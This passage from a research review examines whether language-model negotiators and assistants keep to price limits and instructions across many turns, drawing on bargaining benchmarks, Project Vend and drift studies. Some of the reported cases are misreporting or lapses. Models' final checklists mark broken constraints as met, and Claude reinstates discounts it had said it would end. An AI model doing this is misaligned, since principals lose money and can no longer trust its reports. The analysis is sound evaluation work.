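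Two more arms changed the length of negotiations but don't show whether length affects violations. One gave GPT-5.2 three levels of reasoning effort, and more effort shortened the talks, from 2.95 rounds at the low setting to 2.68 at medium and 2.53 at high. Every negotiation ended in a deal. Liang and Xu give no loss-making rate for the low and high settings, and at medium GPT-5.2 had no loss-making deals to reduce. Any change in the rate could also have come from the extra reasoning, which gives a model more chance to check its arithmetic. The other arm allowed only numerical offers, without messages, and GPT-5-mini took 3.63 rounds instead of 2.43. For that arm, Liang and Xu report agreement, efficiency and the division of profit, but not losses.

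### Compounding risk and bad arithmetic

Liang and Xu say that each round compounds the probability of failure, so weak models do best when talks end quickly. This describes a constant risk per round, not a weakening limit. They give no round-by-round figures to support it, and their no-discounting arm showed the opposite pattern, with the baseline models bargaining for 0.8 of a round longer and signing fewer loss-making deals.

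In their conclusion, they make a conjecture much closer to erosion, that a model's reliability per round may decline as the conversation history grows. They suggest testing this by measuring error rates against the round number, but leave the work to others. Their experiments contain 31,592 rounds in total, so a first version of the test might need only a new analysis of existing records. Few of those rounds will be late ones, though, because the average negotiation lasted about three rounds.

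Liang and Xu also attribute 109 of the 138 loss-making deals to miscalculated revenue, where the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn, and the other 29 to miscalculated costs. Buyers lost money on 109 deals and sellers on 29, so the labels seem to record which side lost rather than why. Elsewhere in the paper, they say a loss could come from bad arithmetic, failure to check the rule or disregard for it.

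The paper's two worked examples do look like bad arithmetic. A low-demand buyer proposed paying $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned privately that this left a small profit. But $2,400 is the full retail price of 40 units, so the buyer would have had to sell every unit just to break even, and on average it stood to lose about $239. A seller proposed 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that the price covered its costs, which were $1,350. In both cases the losing side had proposed the contract, while the rule in the prompt mentions only accepting one.

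A model can make this kind of mistake in its opening offer. If most losses come from such mistakes, the experiment is a better test of whether a model can work out its limit than of whether it keeps to that limit. The phone buyer doesn't have to work out its limit, because its prompt states the $500. The study's loss rates might therefore overstate how often a model would break a stated price limit in a short negotiation, and they are little evidence of what it would do in a long one.

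### Turn limits of five to nine

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, set a maximum length for each negotiation. In most experiments this was a deadline in seconds, but for comparison they also ran talks with a fixed number of turns. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, played a hiring manager and a job candidate who had to agree on seven issues, including salary, vacation and start date. Each side had a private table of points for every option. Each could also take an alternative worth 4,500 points at any time, so that was its walk-away limit.

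The negotiators reached a deal 99 percent of the time with limits of 5, 7 and 9 turns, 98 percent with a limit of 6, and 100 percent with a limit of 8. In all five negotiations that ended without a deal, one side walked away to its alternative before the turns ran out. The model can evidently fit a negotiation into a fixed number of messages.

Sehgal and colleagues do not report how many deals were worth less to one of the parties than its walk-away limit of 4,500 points. A closing rate of 99 percent is possible with no violations or with many. For the timed negotiations, they report the two sides' combined points, which can hide a violation. Under the published point tables, a contract giving the candidate its favorite option on every issue would be worth 19,200 points to the candidate and 1,800 to the manager. The total of 21,000 is higher than the average of about 19,500 for the model's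 final offers in the timed talks, yet the manager would be 2,700 points below its limit. Nothing suggests that the model signed contracts like this one, but they could not be detected from the reported totals.

These experiments also cover a narrow range of lengths. Nine turns make four and a half rounds, and the transcripts averaged 471 words, which leaves little text between the limit and the model's next offer. Sehgal and colleagues warn that longer tasks may fail in different ways.

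### Beyond ten rounds

A short search found no experiments that either keep a model negotiating past ten rounds or pair it with a scripted counterpart that refuses to settle, and that also report violations of its walk-away limit at each length. The search was too narrow to establish that no such experiment exists.

Some existing designs have part of what such an experiment needs. Nguyen and colleagues ran 105,000 simulated freight negotiations with rule-based brokers and another 2,250 with an unconstrained language model, all capped at ten rounds. Their main measures are the agreement rate, the number of rounds, the number of retracted offers and the broker's savings as a share of its price range. A price above the top of that range would make the savings negative, but an average over many deals could easily hide a few such prices. The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues counts breaches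 of the walk-away limit, and experimenters can set its maximum number of rounds. Buyers there cannot lower their offers, so a buyer that has already offered its limit can only repeat the offer, accept, leave or commit a violation, and it faces that choice again in each additional round.

Raising the cap on rounds would not by itself lengthen many negotiations. In the supply-contract experiment, only 24 of the 2,160 main negotiations reached the ten-round cap, so a cap of thirty would have affected about 1 percent of them. Longer negotiations require a counterpart that prolongs the talks. Copies of the same model mostly settle with each other in about three rounds and do not apply the kind of pressure that o3 buyers put on GPT-4.1.

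The results also don't cover models released after late 2025. The nine in the supply-contract experiment range from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, with none from Anthropic, Meta or xAI, and the turn-limit experiment used a single OpenAI model. For the flagship models, zero losses in 720 deals is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent per deal, or 0.13 percent per round. If that upper figure held in every round, just under 4 percent of thirty-round negotiations would include a violation. The share could be much higher if the risk grew with length, which can't be tested with three-round negotiations.

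A direct test could pair the phone buyer with a scripted seller that rejects every offer until a round chosen at random in advance, such as the fifth, tenth, twentieth or fortieth, and then offers the phone for $510. Every buyer still negotiating would get the same offer, and the length would not depend on how either side bargained. The experimenter would also have to count the buyers that offered more than $500 or walked away before that round, since they never reach the final offer. Telling a 1 percent acceptance rate from a 3 percent rate would take roughly 770 negotiations at each length.

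## Offer-by-offer records and agents trading real goods

A record of the buyer's limit and every offer from both sides can show whether the buyer passed its limit gradually or in one jump after a persuasive message.

### A curve fitted to the offers

*LLM Rationalis?* summarizes each negotiator's offers as a curve. The buyers and sellers bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000, and the seller could accept no less than $225,000. Four small OpenAI models each bargained against a copy of themselves 100 times. The comparison group was people who had negotiated over the same house in an earlier study.

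The time-dependent concession function of Faratin and colleagues can speed up towards the deadline or slow down towards it, but it can't do one and then the other. To allow for a slow start, a fast middle and a slow end, *LLM Rationalis?* uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

- offer in turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The S-shaped curve is centered on the price d and flattens out at d − b and d + b. The parameter a sets how quickly the offers move between those two prices, and c shifts the steep part, centered on round c/a. With d at $425, b at $75, a at 0.5 and c at 2.5, the phone buyer never offers more than $500. It offers $353 in round one, $368 in round three, $425 in round five, $482 in round seven and $499 in round ten.

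The Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) measures how much of the negotiation falls outside the steep part:

- CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is the distance between the two sharpest bends in the S. Between them, offers move at least two-thirds as fast as at the steepest point. (The paper's equation for these points gives 1.76, but the correct figure is 1.32.) The phone buyer's index is 0.74 because the buyer makes most of its concession in about 2.6 of the ten rounds. The index is near 1 when the concession comes in a short burst and near 0 when it is spread over the whole negotiation.

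| Negotiators | Median deal | Buyer's CRI | Seller's CRI | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 | 5.0 |

By these figures, which are for negotiations in ordinary language, the human buyers made most of their concession in about two turns, while the GPT-4.1-mini buyers spread theirs over nearly the whole exchange. The pattern was similar when the two sides could send only numbers, with an index of 0.60 for human buyers and 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini buyers.

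The index does not measure violations, because it is calculated without the limit. If the phone buyer added $100 to every offer, it would finish at $599 and its index would still be 0.74.

The end of the curve is more promising, since a buyer's offers should flatten out at or below its limit. The paper's appendix states that d − b and d + b match the negotiators' reservation prices, which would rule out any overshoot. But the fitting procedure doesn't ensure this, because it picks the four parameters that bring the curve closest to the recorded offers without using the reservation prices of $225,000 and $235,000. The paper also publishes no values of b, so the match can't be checked.

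The published values of d give some reason to doubt it. The median is $230,500 for the human buyers and $225,000 for all four models' buyers. If d is the middle of the curve, a model buyer with the median d whose curve ended at $235,000 would have to start at $215,000 and raise its offers well above the prices at which these models usually closed. (Elsewhere the paper describes d as the opening offer, so even this reading is uncertain.) It seems more likely that the buyers' curves flattened out wherever the talks happened to end.

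The fit is also fragile because a negotiation of five or six turns gives at most about six points per side from which to estimate the curve's four parameters. A tanh curve always levels off, so if a buyer raised its offer by $15 every round and went past its $500 limit without slowing, the fitted curve would still have a plateau somewhere beyond the last offer. That plateau would come from the choice of function and would not be evidence that the buyer was respecting a limit.

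The sellers come closer to violating their limits than the buyers do. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the median deal was $225,000, exactly the seller's floor, so at least half of the deals closed at or below it. The paper does not report how many closed below. The middle half of the prices was $1,400 to $2,000 wide, which could mean that every deal fell between $225,000 and $227,000 or that many closed below the floor.

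Prices can cluster at the seller's floor even if sellers hold their limits. Sellers using several of the models disclosed their limit early, against instructions, and a buyer who knows the seller will accept $225,000 has no reason to offer more. In another set of scenarios, which varied each side's bargaining power, the buyer's prompt also gave $225,000 as its target price, alongside the $235,000 ceiling. Some deals in that set clustered at the ceiling instead. GPT-4.1-nano's median price was exactly $235,000 in most of those scenarios when the prompt included details of the house. All the medians in that set fell within the two limits, but many individual deals can be past a limit even when the median is exactly on it.

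### A carrier's five turns

De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) print some of the offers in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*. They simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggle over the price of moving a load. Most of the negotiators were conventional programs, but the researchers also tested nine language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. A negotiation lasts up to twelve turns, six for each side. The prompt gives the model its exact limits, and the software rejects any offer or acceptance outside them, as well as any offer that takes back an earlier concession. After a rejection, the model gets two more tries and forfeits the negotiation if both fail.

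In one record, Llama 3.1 8B, acting as a carrier, opened at $2,734.31 and came down $129.40, or just under 5 percent, to $2,604.91 over five turns. The negotiation ended in a deal. The record doesn't include the carrier's limit, but the market's rules require a carrier's prices to be within 7.5 percent of the route's reference price. For both prices to be legal, the reference price must have been between about $2,544 and $2,816, which puts the floor between about $2,353 and $2,605. The carrier may therefore have stopped at its limit or as much as about $250 above it.

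In another record, Qwen2.5 72B, as a shipper, raised its price from $2,800 to $2,975 over five offers, and the other side rejected the last one at the final turn. Both sequences look like orderly, gradual concession. But the logs contain only the language model's moves, so they can't show whether it conceded in response to the other side or continued its own pattern.

The averages suggest that some models ended up close to their limits. As carriers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B closed at an average of $113 and $136 below the reference price. The market draws reference prices evenly between $800 and $3,000, so the average floor should be about $143 below the reference price. The comparison is rough, because a separate matching step decides which agreed deals count and the routes in these tests may not match the expected average. But a carrier that regularly sells this close to its floor relies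 heavily on the software to block lower prices.

In one published case, a model does seem to have tried to exceed its limit. DeepSeek-R1 7B, as a shipper, tried to accept at turn seven when no available offer was within its permitted range. The carrier had already had three turns, so the model was almost certainly trying to accept a price above its ceiling. The software refused, and the model made a legal offer on its next try. Two turns later it sent an acceptance in the wrong format three times in a row and forfeited.

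One attempt is not evidence of erosion, but it shows that when a tournament enforces limits, its prices and profits don't record attempts to cross them. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues have released the logs of every call to the models. Counting the refused offers and acceptances by turn could give a first estimate of the per-round risk, though only for these models and within twelve turns.

### A remembered price that did not hold

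Longer histories raise a different problem, because the software may delete the early part of them. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave a model ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run online shops, buying stock from suppliers by chat. Ordinary program code sets the suppliers' prices, and a second language model only puts them into words. Fan and colleagues chose this design partly because an eloquent buyer could persuade a language model playing the supplier to sell below its own minimum price.

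On day 83 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to buy another 50 units of a herbal medicine. It reminded the supplier that the last lot had cost ¥103.11 a unit.

| GPT-5.6 Sol's offer | Supplier's reply |
|---|---|
| ¥102.00 | ¥131.44 |
| ¥103.11 | ¥118.92 |
| ¥110.00, described as final | ¥116.74 |

The agent settled at ¥116.74, ¥13.63 more than it had paid before. It quoted the old price correctly in the middle of the negotiation, so forgetting cannot explain the increase.

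This was still not a violation. The ¥103.11 was a price from an earlier deal, and the market reference price for reselling the product was ¥199.75, so the purchase left plenty of room for profit. The "final" ¥110 was not a limit either. Negotiators often call an offer final when it isn't, and anyone who inferred the agent's limit from its messages would have wrongly counted a violation here. The supplier's hidden floor was ¥101.27, so the supplier had also turned down a price it could have accepted.

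In E-Commerce Bench, 66 percent of the negotiations that reached a conclusion closed in three message turns, and none went past round seven. Each run covers a whole year, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,367 model calls per run. The longest run by any model took 3,599. A model therefore conducts a hundred or more short negotiations within a single history that is too long to fit into its context.

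The software handles this by deleting old messages. When the context reaches 120,000 tokens, it removes the oldest material until it has freed 60,000. It deletes whole model replies, each with all the tool results it produced, but always keeps the system message, the first user message and the two newest replies with their tool results. Nothing marks where text was deleted. The software trimmed the context 1,495 times across the 90 runs, or about 17 times a run, and GPT-5.6 Sol's runs averaged 36.

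A walk-away limit written in the system prompt would survive all of these deletions, but the agent would have to write down a limit that the principal sent in a later message, or a ceiling that it had worked out from past prices, to keep it. The software provides a notebook of up to 20 entries that are never deleted, and it shows the agent exactly when old text will disappear. Only 2.1 percent of the models' tool calls went to the notebook, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote in it.

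Most models tended to pay more for an item after getting a good price on it, as one would expect if they lost track of their best deals. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier and measured how far each price was above the lowest the agent had already paid. They then shuffled the order of the prices and measured again. A ratio of 1 between the real and shuffled results means the real order was no better or worse than a random one, and a higher ratio means the agent tended to pay more after a good price. Sixteen of the eighteen models had ratios above 1. The median was 1.37, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio was 1.22, and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the best ratio, 0.83.

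Fan and colleagues name three possible reasons: deletion removed the earlier price, the agents barely used the notebook, and a model does not learn from experience during a run. Their experiment can't separate these. The day-83 session suggests a fourth, that an agent may know its best price and still not insist on it. A test that held the suppliers constant and switched the deletion off would show how much of the drift comes from lost text. But it would still test a benchmark that the agent sets for itself. A good negotiator may sensibly abandon such a benchmark when the supplier will not repeat the price, but has no such discretion over a limit set by a principal.

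### Promises dropped within ten messages

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found lapses in far shorter exchanges. Two agents share a stock of resources, such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular combinations of them. Each agent sends up to five messages, and then both choose what to buy, separately and at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. Each game has four of these rounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all pairings, producing 2,880 decisions.

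The agents overdrew the supply in 15.7 percent of cases. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and by its labels an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 percent of those cases. From the agents' private reasoning, Yao and colleagues could see two ways this happened. In what they call proposer amnesia, an agent suggests a split but, when it is time to buy, calculates a new one from scratch without mentioning its own proposal. In the other pattern, an agent proposes a plan, its partner accepts, and the agent then switches to a purchase that would earn it more.

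For a walk-away limit, proposer amnesia is more worrying than switching to a more profitable purchase. In proposer amnesia, the agent reasons as if its own proposal, made only a few messages earlier, were not in the transcript. A phone buyer that worked out each offer from the seller's latest message alone could similarly exceed its $500 limit at any point in the talks. Switching has no such parallel, because the phone buyer gains nothing by paying more than its limit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated a breakdown in shared understanding from rational defection.

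They also tested whether the agents simply lacked information by letting both see each other's projects from the start in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The share of cases in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5 to 1 percent, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. These labels are approximate, since on a sample of 40 cases the labelling model agreed only moderately with human readers for most labels (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

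A longer shared history affected the agents differently. In some games, one agent's context was wiped after each decision, so its partner was effectively new to it. Wiping lowered the share of best possible outcomes by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, while Sonnet did slightly better. But when two Qwen agents with fully compatible goals had settled on a poor division, they repeated it 61 percent of the time with their history intact and 21 percent of the time after a wipe, although the second figure rests on only 24 cases. Here the accumulated text made the model more likely to stick to its earlier choice. The same tendency could help a buyer that has been holding at $500 but harm one that has been adding $15 a round.

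In all of these records, the principal plays no part once the negotiation has begun, so any change in what the agent will accept comes from the agent. If a principal can change the limit during the negotiation, the record would also need to include the principal's instructions.

### Claude as a shopkeeper and as a go-between

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 sell real goods for real money. For about a month, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging service. According to the published part of its instructions, Claude was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. That part set no minimum price for any item. The natural limit was each product's cost, which Claude had to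 find out for itself.

Claude sold some goods below that limit. When customers took an interest in metal cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into discount codes, and it gave some items away. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

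The return of the discounts looks the most like erosion, since Claude had stated a rule and then stopped following it, but there are other possible explanations. Claude's full history was too long for its context window, so it relied on notes, and it may never have recorded the rule in them. Or it may have remembered the rule and given in to the next polite request, as a model might in the first round of any negotiation. The loss on the cubes could have happened without a long history, because a price quoted without looking up the cost can be wrong on the first day.

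These stories are also not enough to estimate the risk, which would require knowing how many requests Claude refused and granted, and when in each conversation it gave in. The customers were employees who knew they were dealing with an experiment, and some enjoyed testing it. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made the shopkeeper check costs before quoting a price, and the shop's finances improved. Because both the model and the procedure changed, the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

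In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Claude agents then bargained over the employees' belongings for both buyers and sellers, without checking back with them, and closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Each buyer had a $100 budget for all purchases. An agent could stay well within that budget and still pay more for an item than the employee it represented would have wanted, so the budget alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent broke a walk-away limit on a single deal.

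Anthropic also compared a stronger Claude model with a weaker one. People whose agents ran on the stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. A person's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that their agent kept to its limit. Checking that requires comparing each price with the limit the person gave in the interview.

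## Long conversations outside bargaining: turn count and position in the context

Records of bargaining rarely run past ten rounds, and some omit the walk-away limit. Conversations about other tasks have no seller, but they avoid both problems because the experimenter chooses the instruction, keeps the conversation going and checks each reply against the instruction.

Each round gives the phone buyer another seller message to answer and another chance to exceed its $500 limit. It also puts more text between the limit and the buyer's next offer. To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Ten one-line exchanges add ten replies but only a few hundred tokens, while a pasted manual adds many tokens but few replies. If the extra replies cause the buyer to exceed its limit, a developer should cap the number of rounds, but if the added distance is the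 cause, trimming the transcript would be enough.

### Instruction drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of instruction drift, using chatbots that are now old, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might require every reply to be in French, and the other might require joyful replies. After eight rounds, they returned to each round and replaced the partner's message with a probe question, such as what the model does in London as a tourist. The model answered with the conversation up to that point in its context. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, which for the French prompt was the probability that the answer was in French. The probe answers never entered the conversation, so they could not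 affect later rounds. The same method would work on the phone buyer. After each round, an experimenter could ask for the highest price it would accept and then discard the answer.

Li and colleagues ran LLaMA2-chat-70B through 200 of these conversations, pairing prompts at random from a set of 100. The average score fell significantly within the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. The model also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. A buyer that took on the seller's aims in this way would favor a higher price. This may not carry over to bargaining, though, because a partner's French or joyful tone shows in every message and is easy to copy, while a wish for a high price is not a style of speech. Li and colleagues also tested a partner with no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the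 drift.

To look for a cause, they measured the share of attention that one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share hardly changed within a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over the text, the share would have shrunk a little with every token, whoever wrote it. The drops between replies suggest that the other speaker's text displaces the instructions more than the model's own words do.

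Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which they prove for a simplified transformer. Each token corresponds to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The system prompt's tokens occupy a narrow cone of directions, and whatever the model writes from them stays close to that cone. The other speaker's words can point elsewhere, which widens the cone and leaves the system prompt with a smaller share of it. If this is right, the phone buyer's own long replies would do little to weaken its limit, but a talkative seller would weaken it. The evidence is limited because it comes from one attention head in one small model and shows only that attention and obedience fell together. Xiang later found that attention weights can miss most of a prompt's influence, which further weakens the link between attention and obedience.

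Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention, π, to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and leaves the remainder for the rest of the text. With k at 0.5, a 10 percent share becomes about 32 percent. They compared this with repeating the system prompt, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test by about the same amount. Split-softmax did better early in the conversation, and repetition did better late. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a model through a company's interface can't apply it.

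These experiments cannot separate the effect of more replies from the effect of greater distance in the context, because every round added both. They also used models with context windows as small as 4,096 tokens.

### Constraints that models can recite and still break

A newer experiment holds the number of rounds fixed and changes what the user says in them. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, used seven models from five providers as research assistants. Each conversation starts from a brief with a research question, a few forbidden moves and five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size. There are 38 briefs and 234 hard constraints in all. The system prompt orders the model to track the constraints, to refuse any refinement that would break one and to end every answer with a checklist. Kruthof ran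 each brief twice with each model in each of four conditions:

- single: the model writes one proposal
- neutral: six rounds, with a user who writes only "Continue." between the first message and the request for a final proposal
- pressure: six rounds, with a user who keeps asking for more, such as a more novel design, a clearer mechanism or one more component
- checkpointed: the pressure conversation with two added pauses in which the model goes back over the brief

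Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the final proposals from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal respects every hard constraint, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 means it clearly breaks one.

After each of the first five rounds, Kruthof also had the model reproduce the constraints word for word in a side exchange kept out of the conversation. The models could nearly always do this. All 1,423 completed final recitals got at least 80 percent of the items right. Kruthof calls a run "knows-but-violates" if the model reached that threshold but its final proposal scored below 4.

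| Model | Knows-but-violates under pressure, Opus judge | Same, GPT-5.4 judge | Individual constraints not met, single proposal | Individual constraints not met, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
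| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |

The last two columns, which come from the Opus judge, are the relevant comparison with a negotiation, because a research proposal has five to eight constraints and the phone buyer has one limit. Llama departed from the brief in 93 percent of its pressure conversations but failed only about 15 percent of the individual constraints. For most of the models, pressure roughly doubled a small rate of failed constraints, but the increase is statistically clear only for Llama and Qwen.

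"Violates" is also a strong word for most of what the judges found. Opus gave about nine in ten of the knows-but-violates proposals a 3, which means a constraint was stretched but not broken. Opus scored 4.3 percent of all pressure proposals below 3, while GPT-5.4 scored 26.6 percent below 3. Kruthof therefore had people rate 109 proposals without knowing which model or condition produced them. They found a clearly broken constraint in 2 of 26 single proposals, 3 of 14 neutral ones, 15 of 41 pressure ones and 10 of 28 checkpointed ones. On the proposals that both people and a model checked constraint by constraint, people marked 27 constraints as broken and the model judges (GPT-5.4 for Sonnet's proposals, Opus for the rest) marked none.

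#### Extra rounds or pressure

Pressure lowered the judges' average score by 0.32 points relative to single proposals and by 0.33 relative to neutral conversations, so five extra rounds without pressure made almost no difference to the judges' scores. Human raters, by contrast, gave averages of 3.69 to single proposals, 3.00 to neutral conversations and 2.59 to conversations with pressure. If those averages are right, the extra rounds caused more than half of the drop. But the neutral average came from only 14 conversations, and Kruthof points out that "Continue." is itself a mild invitation to elaborate.

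The length of the text explains little. The gap between pressure and neutral conversations stayed the same after Kruthof controlled for token count. Llama had the shortest transcripts, averaging about 4,300 tokens, and the most lapses according to the Opus judge. No conversation filled more than 6.3 percent of its model's context window. Sonnet's transcripts were the longest, averaging about 20,000 tokens, so the range includes the 13,500 tokens that a ten-round negotiation reached in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator.

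Per-round scores are available for two of the models. Opus scored the proposals after each round of 38 pressure conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sixteen proposals had a stretched or broken constraint after round one, 30 after round two and 33 after round five. Assuming no proposal recovered, the risk of a first stretched or broken constraint was 42 percent in round one, 64 percent in round two, when the user first asked for something more novel, and about 14 percent a round after that. The last figure is rough because only eight proposals still had every constraint intact after round two, and they may have had the easiest briefs. Even so, the pattern looks much more like a jump at the user's first push than a slow weakening. With GPT-5.4, the share of proposals with a stretched or broken constraint never exceeded 21 percent in any round, and there was no jump.

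A model can break constraints at a high rate by the end of a conversation for reasons unrelated to the conversation. In a small pilot on coding tasks, Flash-Lite broke or stretched a constraint in 19 of 20 single answers and in 16 of 20 pressure conversations, so the high rate in the conversations does not by itself show drift.

#### Numeric caps and budgets

Resource limits, the type of constraint closest to a walk-away limit, had the worst record. In the five commercial models, the judges found these limits stretched or broken in 25.7 percent of checks under pressure, against 15.7 percent for limits on count or scope and 3.6 percent for plain prohibitions. The other numeric constraints did better, with minimum sample sizes failing in 6.0 percent of checks and time windows in 3.0 percent, much like constraints without numbers. Kruthof found no sign that pressure affects numeric constraints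 more than others, and withdrew an earlier claim that they accounted for most of the damage. Only seven of the 234 constraints are resource limits, so a few awkward briefs could explain the whole difference.

Resource limits may fail in this task because the model has to add up the costs again each time a user asks for another component. The phone buyer only has to compare two numbers, such as an offer of $510 and a limit of $500.

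In one of Kruthof's examples, a brief on measles outbreaks excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Flash-Lite wrote the floor as 1,000 in its first proposal, then repeated that figure in every later checklist and marked the constraint as satisfied each time. When asked to recite the brief, it gave 1,000 after rounds two and four, but correctly gave 10,000 after round five. The error was there from the first reply, so the example doesn't show adherence weakening over the six rounds. Each later reply could copy from a transcript in which the wrong figure appeared more often than the right one.

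#### Is the limit forgotten?

In these conversations, the model could still state its constraint when asked, and a stricter re-grading of 304 recitals barely changed this result. Forgetting, in the sense of being unable to state the constraint, therefore cannot explain most of the lapses.

A model that can recite the constraints when asked may still give them much less weight when asked for a more publishable design, even though they are just as easy to find. The request to list them directs the model to those lines of the brief, and the design request does not. Kruthof also distinguishes having the constraints available from giving them weight, and does not claim to know the mechanism. Xiang's measurements concern the weight, since they show a prompt's influence on the next word fading while the prompt stays in the context.

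A test of a negotiator's memory can therefore miss a failure to hold its limit. For example, a phone buyer might answer "$500" when its principal asks for the limit after round nine, then offer $520 in round ten.

The models' own checklists also failed to warn of violations. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which one of the commercial models had stretched or broken a constraint. The model's final checklist included the constraint in 229 of them, marked as met in 223 and never as unmet. Models openly proposed to change a constraint in only two cases. With checkpoints, the knows-but-violates rate fell from 55 to 36 percent for Qwen but stayed above 90 percent for Llama, which suggests that models differ in how much a reminder changes what they write.

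### Drift in the later middle of care sessions

Real users apply pressure less predictably than scripted ones. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 80 adults aged 65 and over talk to a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime. Each of the six session types had a protocol; in a mood check-in, for example, the assistant was to ask about symptoms and offer no advice. They had GPT-5.4-mini label every assistant reply in 449 sessions as on or off protocol. It labeled 455 of the 4,338 replies as off protocol and found 214 episodes of drift across 160 sessions.

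In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common somewhat past the midpoint. In the sessions on physical wellness, the share of replies that drifted rose from 3 percent in the first tenth of the session to 38 percent between 60 and 70 percent of the way through. Each session had only about ten assistant replies, so the peak came around the seventh.

This pattern resembles erosion but does not establish it. An episode of drift lasted about two replies on average, so part of the rise comes from episodes that had already begun. Viranda and colleagues do not report the per-round risk, which counts only the first lapse. The peak also came before the end, whereas a steady weakening of the instructions would put it at the end. Another possible explanation is that the sessions moved from reflection on habits to planning, and an assistant has more occasions to overstep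 when discussing someone's exercise plan than when greeting them. The phone buyer's position changes similarly, with early offers far from $500 and late ones close to it.

The labels are also weak. In a check on 12 sessions, GPT-5.4-mini caught only 15 of the 30 replies that human annotators had marked as drift, though it raised no false alarms. Viranda and colleagues call the drift analysis exploratory and did not formally test the timing. The sessions still provide some evidence that the timing of drift in ordinary use depends on the task. In the sessions where people reminisced, at most 6 percent of replies were off the protocol in any tenth of the conversation.

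### Where the instruction sits

Position in the context is easier to isolate than turn count, because an experimenter can move an instruction, or add more text around it, without adding rounds. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) ran two such experiments on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters. Both experiments used single prompts rather than dialogues.

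#### System prompt or user message

In the first experiment, the models wrote a short essay that had to follow 10 to 160 rules, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence or a list of forbidden words. A program checked each essay against every rule. Eliav put the same block of rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message.

With 160 rules, Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they came in the user's message than in the system prompt, and the larger Qwen model followed 5.1 points more. Gemini followed 8.7 points fewer and the smaller Qwen model 1.8 points fewer. Sonnet showed no clear difference. Because the effect varies by model, a developer would have to test the model in question to decide whether the phone buyer's $500 limit belongs in the system prompt or the first message.

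The comparison changed the label on the rules (system or user) but hardly changed their position, since they came just before the essay task in both arrangements. It therefore shows how much authority a model gives to each label, not how ten rounds of bargaining affect a model's adherence to a limit that stays in place.

#### The number of rules

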